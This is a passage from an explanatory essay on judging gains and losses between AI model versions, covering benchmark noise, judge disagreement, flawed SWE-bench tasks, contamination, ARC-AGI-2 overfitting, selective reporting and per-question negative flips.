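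The gain of 7.0 points after the re-scoring is 3.5 standard errors, so luck in the tasks or the runs is an unlikely explanation, though the different effort settings could still explain it. However, *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 paper by Solomon Messing, which found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too low. If that applied here, the true standard error would be between 3.3 and 4.9 points, and the gain might not be significant. A paired comparison would probably lower the standard error. Bandi and colleagues say their release includes the models' responses and scores, so outsiders may be able to run one.

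The gain on ARC-AGI-2 is five standard errors, so the exact method of testing it hardly matters. It would still be significant if the true standard error were twice as large. The size of the gain is much less certain, and could be anywhere from about 19 to 43 points.

The Terminal-Bench gain is less than one standard error. Opus 4.6 may well be better at command-line work, and per-task results might show it, but 89 tasks are too few to establish a gain this small from total scores.

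### Small gains are easy to miss

A benchmark can easily miss a real improvement. A test has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if the true difference is at least about 2.8 standard errors. On SWE-bench Verified, that is 7 points with the unpaired formula. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 970 questions, even if the comparison is paired and there is no run noise. With 198 questions, as in GPQA Diamond, and one run per question, a paired test could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. Ten runs per question would lower that minimum to 7.5 points.

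Small steps can add up to a clear gain over several releases. On Scale AI's leaderboard for MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.7 scored 2.3 points more than Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.8 scored 3.1 points more than Opus 4.7. Neither step is significant with the unpaired formula, at 1.2 and 1.8 standard errors. But Opus 4.8 is 5.4 points ahead of Opus 4.6, which is 3.0 standard errors, a significant gain that testing each release only against the previous one would have missed.

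### Eleven comparisons at once

The Opus 4.6 summary table has 11 rows, and each is a separate chance of a false alarm. If the benchmarks were independent and the model hadn't changed at all, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level would be

1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 43%

The chance of at least one false gain would be about 24%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 11 rows, a difference has to exceed about 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. The ARC-AGI-2 gain easily passes this stricter test.

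The 43% figure is somewhat too high because the rows aren't fully independent. Two come from MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, run with and without tools, and two come from τ²-bench. But the system card also contains many results that aren't in the summary table, often at several effort settings, so there are far more than 11 possible comparisons. A reader who searches all of them for a regression will probably find one, even if the model didn't get worse at anything.

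Several weak results can together be stronger evidence than any one of them. Scores rose in nine of the 11 rows. If each row were equally likely to rise or fall, nine or more would rise only about 3% of the time. This is some evidence of a general improvement, but it is weaker than it seems because Anthropic chose the rows and some of them overlap.

### When the judges disagree

Bandi and colleagues measured judge error directly by having three language models mark the answers of 20 models on all 1,000 MCP-Atlas tasks. The judges marked the same answers, so differences between their scores can't come from the choice of tasks or run noise. The results for three Opus versions were as follows.

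| Judge | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | 4.5 to 4.6 | 4.6 to 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.8% | 76.8% | 79.1% | +7.0 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.3% | 73.3% | 75.1% | +7.0 | +1.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 68.5% | 74.8% | 74.5% | +6.3 | −0.3 |

Each model's highest and lowest scores from the three judges differed by 2.1 to 4.6 points, while the standard error of a single score on this benchmark is about 1.5 points. Gemini, the judge used for the leaderboard, gave the highest average pass rate across the 20 models, at 65.4%. GPT-5.4 gave the lowest, at 62.3%.

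Much of this cancels when the same judge scores both versions, because a strict judge lowers both scores. The gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is therefore nearly the same with all three judges. But Opus 4.7 scores higher than Opus 4.6 with two judges and very slightly lower with the third. It ranks second, third or fifth among the 20 models, depending on the judge.

Bandi and colleagues see no sign that judges favour models from their own company, since the Claude judge was the one that put Opus 4.7 fifth, behind models from Google and the Chinese developer of GLM-5.1. They treat small differences near the top of the leaderboard as uncertainty about the marking. Agreement between the judges doesn't prove they are accurate, because all three use the same list of claims, which the authors acknowledge still contains some errors.

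The intervals on the MCP-Atlas leaderboard don't account for errors by the judge. Bandi and colleagues calculate them with a bootstrap. They draw 1,000 tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, work out the pass rate, and do this 10,000 times to see how much the rate varies. Every draw uses marks from the same judge, so the intervals would be about as narrow if that judge were consistently too generous.

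### Working from two totals

Launch tables rarely include results for each task, so readers usually have to work from the two totals and the number of tasks, n. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is close to the standard error of one model's score. For scores near 50%, a difference must therefore be about 100/√n points to be significant. With the more cautious unpaired formula, the threshold is about 140/√n points.

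| Number of tasks | Wang's rule | Unpaired formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 500 | 4.5 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points | 4.4 points |

For scores near 80%, these thresholds are a fifth lower. They are also lower if the developer averaged several runs, but the totals aren't enough to work out by how much. A difference below the threshold from Wang's rule could easily be noise, while one above the unpaired threshold is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of tasks or in the runs. Judging a difference between the two thresholds requires the results for each task. If a language model marked the answers, a gap of two or three points calls for extra caution even on a large benchmark, as the scores for Opus 4.7 show.

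Some leaderboards print an interval beside each score, but two models' scores can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap. On MCP-Atlas, Scale AI gives Opus 4.8 a score of 82.2% ± 2.4 and Claude Opus 5 a score of 85.8% ± 2.1. These intervals overlap, but the gain of 3.6 points is larger than the margin of error for the difference, which is √(2.4² + 2.1²), or 3.2 points, so it is significant at the 5% level.

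## Judging what a gain means

A gain larger than noise can still be hard to interpret, because a percentage point isn't a fixed amount of progress. Its value depends on how hard the remaining tasks are, whether any model could solve them, and whether the new version improved at the skill being tested or only at the test.

### Floors, ceilings and the spread of difficulty

A benchmark's floor is the score of a model that has none of the skill it tests. The floor is close to zero on ARC-AGI-2 and SWE-bench Verified, but about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, from guessing. A model near the floor can improve without its score rising. For example, it may find the cause of more bugs but still fix none of them.

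The ceiling is the highest score a perfect model could get. It is below 100% if some tasks have wrong reference answers or unfair tests.

Between the floor and the ceiling, the value of a point depends on how the difficulty of the tasks is spread. The Rasch model, a formula from educational testing, is a simple way to see this:

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. In one hypothetical benchmark, every task has a difficulty of 0. In another, half the tasks have a difficulty of −3 and the other half +3.

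| Ability | Score if all tasks are equally hard | Score if half are easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 55% |
| 2 | 88% | 63% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% |
| 4 | 98% | 87% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% |

Ability rises by the same amount in each row. On the first benchmark, progress seems to slow almost immediately. On the second, it seems to start slowly, speed up and then slow down again. The choice of tasks produces both patterns, so neither is evidence about the model.

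Real benchmarks also mix easy and hard tasks. A model that solved every issue in SWE-bench Verified except the 45 longest would score 91%, and every further point would have to come from those long tasks.

### The log-odds scale

A common way to allow for floors and ceilings is to convert scores to log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

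log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and Opus 4.6 scored 68.8%. In log-odds, that is a rise from −0.51 to +0.79, or about 1.3 units. A rise from 95% to 98.5% is only 3.5 points, but it is nearly as large in log-odds, at about 1.2 units. A rise of 3.5 points from 50% to 53.5% would be only 0.14 units.

When a score rises from 37.6% to 68.8%, the share of failed tasks halves, from 62.4% to 31.2%. A rise from 95% to 98.5% cuts that share by 70%, from 5% to 1.5%. Someone who has to check and repair every failure would notice the second change at least as much as the first.

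Here is the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 on both scales, with Scale AI's re-scored results for MCP-Atlas:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | 68.8% | +31.2 | +1.30 |
| τ²-bench (telecom) | 98.2% | 99.3% | +1.1 | +0.96 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.0% | 91.3% | +4.3 | +0.45 |
| MCP-Atlas | 69.8% | 76.8% | +7.0 | +0.36 |
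| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.8% | 65.4% | +5.6 | +0.24 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 80.8% | −0.1 | −0.01 |

The telecom row moves from near the bottom of the list to second place, but I wouldn't be the only reader to distrust it.

Using Anthropic's unrounded score of 99.25% for Opus 4.6 lowers the gain from 0.96 to 0.89 units, so part of the 0.96-unit gain came from rounding.

Small errors matter this much because log-odds stretch the ends of the scale, but they also stretch the noise there. On 120 puzzles, a score of 95% is six failures and 98.5% is about two. The standard error of the difference between them is about 0.86 units, so a gain of 1.2 could easily be luck. For the rise from 37.6% to 68.8%, the standard error is only 0.27 units.

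The conversion also assumes that all tasks are equally hard. On the invented benchmark with easy and hard halves, raising ability from 0 to 1 raises the log-odds of the total score by only 0.2. The conversion assumes a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100% as well. If a model goes from 90% to 94% on a benchmark where 5% of the tasks are impossible, the ordinary formula gives a gain of 0.55 units, but the gain on the solvable tasks alone is 1.65 units.

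Even if these assumptions hold, a gain of one log-odds unit on a puzzle test isn't the same amount of progress as a gain of one unit on a coding test. Log-odds are most useful for comparing gains at different points on the same benchmark.

### SWE-bench Verified near its ceiling

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about a third of the issues in August 2024 to 80.9% with Opus 4.5 in November 2025. An Anthropic model later reached 93.9%. Between the last two results, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by flaws in the benchmark.

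OpenAI selected 138 issues that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the issues (59.4%). In 49, the tests require a detail that the description doesn't. For example, one set of tests for Pylint, a code checker, imports a function called get_annotation, but the issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

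In another 26 issues, the tests check for things that the description leaves out. For example, a SymPy task describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining seven issues have various other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited issues, which OpenAI chose because a strong model struggled with them. The 82 faulty issues make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, still more than the 5 to 10% Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

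If no model could pass any of the 82 faulty issues, the ceiling would be 83.6%, less than three points above Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. But one model scored 93.9%, which leaves only about 30 failures, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82. A model may pass a faulty issue by guessing the name that the tests require, or because it saw the real fix in training.

OpenAI found evidence of the latter. GPT-5.2 solved 31 issues that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced that parameter.

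OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every issue in the benchmark, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some issues. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word, and Gemini reproduced the fix for one task when given only the task's identification number.

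This is good evidence that all three were trained on some of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from it. Contamination affects a comparison between versions less than it affects a single score, because two versions trained on much the same data may have memorized the same fixes. But it does distort the comparison if the newer version was trained on more of the answers.

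Some faults make the benchmark too easy instead. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the research organisation METR, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed AI-written code changes that had passed the tests and would have rejected many of them. So passing the tests is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good repair.

OpenAI urged other developers to join it in dropping SWE-bench Verified. It had a commercial interest in doing so, since Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 on the benchmark. But it published the faulty tasks it describes, so others can check them, and its first evidence of contamination came from its own models.

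Given the audit, many of the issues that both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed were probably unfair, so even a more skilled model might have gained only a few points. The flat score between the two versions is therefore weak evidence that coding skill stopped improving.

Tests with more room for improvement did show gains. OpenRCA consists of 335 software failures, and the model has to find the cause of each in a large volume of system records. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 fully identified 117 causes, compared with 90 for Opus 4.5. That gain of 8 percentage points is about 2.2 standard errors with the unpaired formula. Diagnosing failures is a different skill from repairing code, but a closely related one.

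### The replacement had the same problem

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Its 731 public tasks cover several programming languages and are longer than those in Verified. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also switched its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro as scores on Verified neared the ceiling, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

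Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then examined the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

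The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That estimate is lower than OpenAI's partly because it counts only unsolvable tasks, while OpenAI's "broken" tasks also include some whose tests are so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers listed weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

Excluding those, about 25% of the tasks have faults that should mostly block correct solutions. That would limit scores to about 75%, yet the best model scored 80.3%. As with SWE-bench Verified, models seem to pass some tasks that a good programmer working only from the description would fail.

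The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Testers can prevent this, as Epoch AI does with SWE-bench Verified, by deleting all history after each task's starting point from their copies of the projects and blocking network access.

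The 57-point rise on SWE-bench Pro is too large for faulty tasks to explain, since about 70% of the tasks are sound. But once a model's score is close to the share of sound tasks, a further gain may come from better programming, luckier guesses about hidden tests or a better memory of the original fixes.

### ARC-AGI-2 from 3% to 95%

ARC-AGI-2 went from almost unsolved to almost solved in sixteen months.

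| Model | Date | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% | −3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37.6% | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 68.8% | +0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | +2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | +3.1 |

The 95.0% comes from OpenAI's own launch table. The ARC Prize foundation verified the score for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in a review of that model.

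The first three steps are similar in percentage points (35, 31 and 26) but differ more in log-odds (3.0, 1.3 and 2.2). The 3.0 figure is imprecise because it depends on a starting score of 3%, which is only three or four puzzles. The last step, from 95.0% to 95.8%, is one more puzzle solved, so ARC-AGI-2 is now saturated.

Faulty tasks are a much smaller concern here than in SWE-bench because people have solved every puzzle, so the highest achievable score should be close to 100%. The harder problem is deciding what the models got better at.

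### General reasoning or practice at a kind of puzzle

The design of ARC-AGI-2 is one reason to think the gain reflects general reasoning. Each puzzle has its own rule and the scored ones are secret, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help much. Anthropic also says it didn't train Opus 4.6 specifically for the benchmark.

Opus 4.6 did train on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the previous version of the benchmark, which has the same format. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public training puzzles for ARC-AGI-2 include 400 from ARC-AGI-1. Opus 4.6 therefore had practice with puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation offers as preparation for the newer test. If Opus 4.5 had less of this practice, some of the 31-point gain may come from the extra practice.

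Chollet and colleagues, who run the benchmark, believe that models now overfit to both versions. They describe a subtler form of overfitting than the usual memorising of training examples, which secret test puzzles would expose. If the public and secret puzzles are very similar, a model trained on a lot of material like the public ones can do well on the secret ones without having seen them and without being equally good at other kinds of problem.

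Chollet and colleagues' evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation sends each puzzle as a grid of numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours the benchmark uses for those numbers. They conclude that the model's training data contained many ARC puzzles, though they can't tell whether Google did this on purpose or how much it raised the score.

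Small specialised systems are further evidence that practice can raise scores considerably. The winner of the foundation's 2025 competition scored 24% on the private puzzles using many artificially generated training examples. A network with only 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored 8%, more than twice o3's score. Neither system is a general reasoner. A large developer could also generate puzzles for its models to practise on.

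A harness can also raise scores. The company Poetiq built a program that made Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its solutions, and Gemini's ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 31% to 54% with no change to the model.

The other benchmarks in the Opus 4.6 table also count against the broadest reading. If reasoning in general had improved by 1.3 units, one would expect gains larger than 0.45 on difficult science questions and 0.24 on command-line work. This comparison is rough because those benchmarks also depend on knowledge and their tasks vary widely in difficulty.

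But overfitting can't easily explain everything. Chollet and colleagues themselves credit reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They also say these models can adapt to tasks somewhat outside their training if their training covered the broader subject.

Good performance on a new format is better evidence of general improvement than a higher score on the old one. After GPT-6 Astra did well on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize called the model "meaningful progress towards generalization". But it said it wasn't claiming that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Astra's result is evidence that it improved generally, but it doesn't show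 how much of Opus 4.6's earlier gain was general.

The 31-point gain on ARC-AGI-2 probably means that models became much better at working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, though an unknown part of the gain probably came from practice with this kind of puzzle. It gives little reason to expect a similar gain in legal analysis or experimental design.

### Checking for contamination with public and private tasks

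Testers can look for contamination by publishing only part of a benchmark. If they divide the tasks at random, the public and private parts should be about equally hard. A model that does much better on the public part may have seen it in training.

Bandi and colleagues split MCP-Atlas at random into a public half and a private half. They released the requests, the correct claims and a worked solution for each task in the public half. Among the 20 models they tested, the public score minus the private score ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points. Only Kimi K2.5 did better on the private half. The gap averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's and 4.8 for Anthropic's.

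Bandi and colleagues say these gaps are a reason to investigate but aren't direct evidence of memorisation. They are right to be cautious. For a model that passes 70% of tasks, the standard error of the gap is about 2.9 points, so a five-point gap could be due to chance. All the models were also tested on the same two halves, so if the public half happened to be slightly easier, nearly every gap would be positive.

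An easier public half wouldn't explain why OpenAI's gaps are larger than the others. But the groups are small, and the models connect to the test through different companies' software, which may also contribute to the difference.

For a comparison between versions, it helps to see whether the gain also appears on the private tasks. Scale AI's leaderboard gives public and overall scores, and because the halves are equal, the private score is twice the overall score minus the public score:

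| MCP-Atlas tasks | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public half | 73.4% | 79.0% | +5.6 |
| Private half | 66.2% | 74.6% | +8.4 |

The gain is at least as large on the private tasks, so memorised public answers are unlikely to explain it. The difference between 5.6 and 8.4 is within the noise.

This check can't detect the kind of overfitting that Chollet and colleagues describe, because practice with similar puzzles raises the public and private scores together. It also doesn't work for SWE-bench Verified, because all the original fixes are on GitHub. Private tasks may also leak, and Chollet and colleagues acknowledge some risk of this for ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set.

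Dates can also suggest contamination. Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The competition took place in February 2025, and the model's training data includes web pages up to May 2025. Anthropic warns that contamination may have inflated the score.

### Which benchmarks reach the launch table

Developers choose which results to put in a launch table. Anthropic left AIME out of its summary table for Opus 4.6, which was probably wise given its doubts about the score, but other omissions can be harder for readers to judge.

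τ²-bench has separate parts for a shop, a telecom company and an airline. Anthropic reported the first two for Opus 4.6 and omitted the airline. It explained that it had found loopholes in the airline's policies while testing Opus 4.5, and that the public version of the benchmark didn't yet include corrections. This is a reasonable ground for distrusting the airline score. It also means that the table shows two gains on τ²-bench, while readers can't see whether the third result was a gain or a loss.

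Selective reporting can create an apparent improvement even if every published score is accurate. Suppose a developer tests a new version on 20 benchmarks, its true performance is the same as the old version's, and each score difference has a standard error of 3 points. If the developer publishes only the ten best results, they will show an average gain of about 2.3 points.

The list of benchmarks also changes from one launch to the next. For GPT-6.2 in November 2026, thezvi lists nine benchmarks from OpenAI's charts and says they are, as usual, "somewhat selected". None of the nine was in Anthropic's table for Opus 4.6 nine months earlier, and one is an internal OpenAI test. Newer benchmarks often replace saturated ones for good reasons, but each replacement gives the developer another chance to choose which results to report.

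Readers can limit the effect by choosing which benchmarks to compare before they see the new scores. The benchmarks in the previous launch table are a convenient choice. If the new table omits one of them, an outside tester may have the missing score, and the developer may explain the omission in a footnote or the system card.

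## Finding the losses that a total hides

Even a benchmark that stays in the launch table can conceal losses. If each version attempts each task once, the change in its score is

change in score = (tasks newly solved − tasks newly failed) / number of tasks

Suppose a new version solves 100 tasks that the old one failed, and fails 80 that the old one solved. On a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, its score rises by (100 − 80)/1,000, or 2 percentage points. The score would rise by the same amount if the new version gained 20 tasks and lost none. But a customer whose work resembles the 80 lost tasks would be worse off only in the first case.

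The 80 lost tasks are negative flips. The negative flip rate is usually their share of all tasks, which is 8% here. Some researchers instead divide by the number of tasks the old version solved, which would give 16% if it solved 500. Rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

The two totals only loosely limit the number of negative flips, which can't exceed the number of tasks the new version fails. Opus 4.6 failed 19.2% of SWE-bench Verified, so in a single run with that score, anywhere from almost none to all 96 of its failures could be issues that Opus 4.5 had solved.

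### Negative flips before today's models

The idea comes from research on image recognition. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, imagined an update to photo software that mislabels pictures the old version got right. They compared two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences were losses, replacing one copy with the other would turn 5.2% of the images from right to wrong (negative flips) and leave overall accuracy unchanged.

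Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, found the same pattern in language models. They adapted Llama 1 and its successor, Llama 2, to HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the questions were negative flips, so slightly more must have flipped from wrong to right.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of commercial chatbots, compared the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

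Some answers change even between runs of the same version, so not every change comes from the update. In an opinion survey, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between the March and June versions. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, its answers differed on 2.8% of questions for March and 7.0% for June.

### Why one run per task misleads

Suppose a model's chance of solving a task falls from 90% to 40%, which is a severe loss. If each version tries the task once, there are three possible outcomes:

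- The old version succeeds and the new one fails, with a chance of 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%.
- Both succeed or both fail, with a chance of 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42%.
- The old version fails and the new one succeeds, with a chance of 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%.

A single run per version therefore misses the loss nearly half the time. Single runs also often differ when nothing has changed. If both versions have a 50% chance of solving a task, their results will differ half the time.

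Evaluators can estimate each version's chance of success on a task by running the task repeatedly. A reliable change is a shift in that chance that repeated sampling shows to be larger than noise. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrowed the idea from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to decide whether a patient has really improved. Cacioli asked small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) 2,000 exam questions, ten times each.

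Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but Cacioli classed 10.3% of the questions as reliably worse and 11.0% as reliably better. Single-run results were available for 425 of the questions that reliably changed, and 179 of those (42%) did not flip in single runs. Of the 329 questions that did flip in single runs, 83 (25%) had not reliably changed.

These error rates come from one pair of small models and are accurate only if ten runs classified the questions correctly, which is doubtful for some questions. Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to see how many apparent changes chance could produce. For the other pair in the study, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, there were no more losses than shuffling could produce.

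### Fifty runs per question, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) applied a stricter version of this method to three successive OpenAI models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It used 900 questions from three public benchmarks: 500 on graduate-level knowledge from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad mathematics problems from Omni-MATH hard, and 300 IFBench requests with precise instructions that a program can check. Each model answered every question 50 times at medium effort, for a total of 135,000 responses. The requests sent to each model differed only in the model name.

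For each question, Xu and Wu compared the two versions' counts of correct answers with a Fisher exact test. The test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if both versions were equally likely to answer correctly. If one version gets a question right 45 times out of 50 and the other 30 times, that probability is about 0.1%. Because they tested hundreds of questions, they also applied a correction meant to keep false alarms to 5% of the changes they report.

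A question also had to shift by at least 20 percentage points to count as reliably better or worse. Xu and Wu called a question practically equivalent if the whole 95% interval for its shift lay between −20 and +20 points, and they called the remaining questions inconclusive.

They then checked the procedure against chance. For each question, they pooled the 100 answers from the two versions, assigned the version labels at random and repeated the whole analysis, 1,000 times in all. In at least 95% of these repetitions, the procedure found no reliable changes at all. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the changes in the real data:

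| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in points | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
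| GPT-5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 21.7% |

Every row contains both gains and losses. Omni-MATH hard had the largest rise, 7.3 points, but GPT-5.5 solved six of its problems less reliably than GPT-5.4 did. On IFBench, results improved on 11.3% of the requests and worsened on 8.3%, for a net gain of 1.9 points.

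The last two percentages differ by 3.0, not 1.9, because the total reflects the size of every shift. A question whose success rate rises from 30% to 70% counts as one reliable improvement but adds only 0.4 of a question to the total. Shifts too small or uncertain to count as reliable also affect the total.

Losses from successive upgrades can't be added together either. On Omni-MATH hard, 23% of the problems changed reliably from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and 24% from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but only 15% changed between GPT-5.4 and Sol, because the second upgrade reversed some of the changes from the first. A customer who skips a version therefore has to compare their current version directly with the new one.

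In Xu and Wu's data, comparing single runs also missed more than half of the 457 reliable changes across the nine rows. When they drew one answer at random from each version, 232 of the changes showed no flip, and 18 showed a flip in the wrong direction.

The shares in the table aren't estimates for ordinary use, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks that still left these models room to change. They tested 30 questions from each candidate benchmark and kept it only if, on at least 35% of them, some model was right between 10% and 90% of the time. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro failed this screening because the models got most of their questions consistently right or wrong. On tasks where models are that consistent, both gains and losses would probably be rarer.

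The small number of mathematics problems also limits the estimate. Fifty runs are good evidence that GPT-5.5 got worse at those six problems, but it could plausibly have got worse at anywhere from about 3% to 12% of all olympiad problems of this kind.

The study also covers only one company's models at one effort setting, on questions that a model answers in a single turn. The amount of work done at medium effort differed between versions, with GPT-5.4 producing about 7,650 tokens per mathematics problem and GPT-5.5 about 3,700. Customers who use another setting or run long tasks with tools may see different losses.

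### Strict and loose scoring

IFBench has two official scoring rules. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring applies the same checks after a fixed set of formatting adjustments, so some layout errors don't count as failures.

From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points, from 64.6% to 60.7%. The loose score fell by only 0.04 points, and both models scored about 69.7%. Almost all of the strict-score loss was in formatting. Out of 15,000 responses, those that failed only because of formatting rose from 771 to 1,352, while other wrong responses went from 4,528 to 4,534.

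A person reading the response may not notice the formatting, but a program that requires an exact layout may reject the response. This is why Xu and Wu use strict scoring for their main results and report the loose scores beside them.

Sol scored 4.1 points lower than GPT-5.5 on Omni-MATH hard because it gave more wrong answers, not because of formatting. GPT-5.5 had 26 format failures in 5,000 responses, and Sol had none.

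In a 2023 comparison of two GPT-4 versions, strict and loose scoring gave opposite results. Chen and colleagues gave each version fifty easy programming problems and submitted its responses directly to an automatic checker. The share that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When they removed everything except the code, the share rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

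An early version of the study didn't check whether the code was correct after such cleaning. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticised that omission and argued that a change in a model's behaviour isn't necessarily a loss of capability. It also acknowledged that such a change can affect users in much the same way, since a product built on the old behaviour may stop working. The strict score is therefore useful for showing whether existing software will break, while the loose score helps to show whether changing the prompt or the software might fix it.

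### Upgrading a model used as a judge

Negative flips in an LLM judge can also distort measurements of other systems. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade how well passages answered search queries, on a scale from 0 to 3. They kept the instructions fixed and compared the grades with those of human assessors.

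From Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite, agreement with human graders rose on both test collections, by 7.3 and 3.1 points. But the newer version got 5.7% of the grades wrong where its predecessor had been right.

With the same instructions, the loss was much larger in the move from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, at 28.0%. This must be a share of all grades, which means GPT-5 mini lost nearly half of the grades that GPT-4o mini got right. Yu and colleagues describe it as over a quarter of the older model's correct grades, but agreement started between 56% and 60%, so losing 28% of the correct grades would have lowered it by at most 17 points, and it fell by 20 to 22.

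The result also depended on the instructions. When the models instead worked through a list of questions about each passage, GPT-5 mini agreed with the humans more often than GPT-4o mini did, and the negative flip rate was 11.5%. A team that tested the upgrade with one set of instructions would have learned little about its effect under the other.

Yu and colleagues repeated the test three times for the Gemini Flash models on one of the collections, and the totals hardly changed. This supports their comparisons of totals for those models, but the individual grades may still have varied between runs, so some of the flips may be noise.

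### Predicting which tasks will get worse

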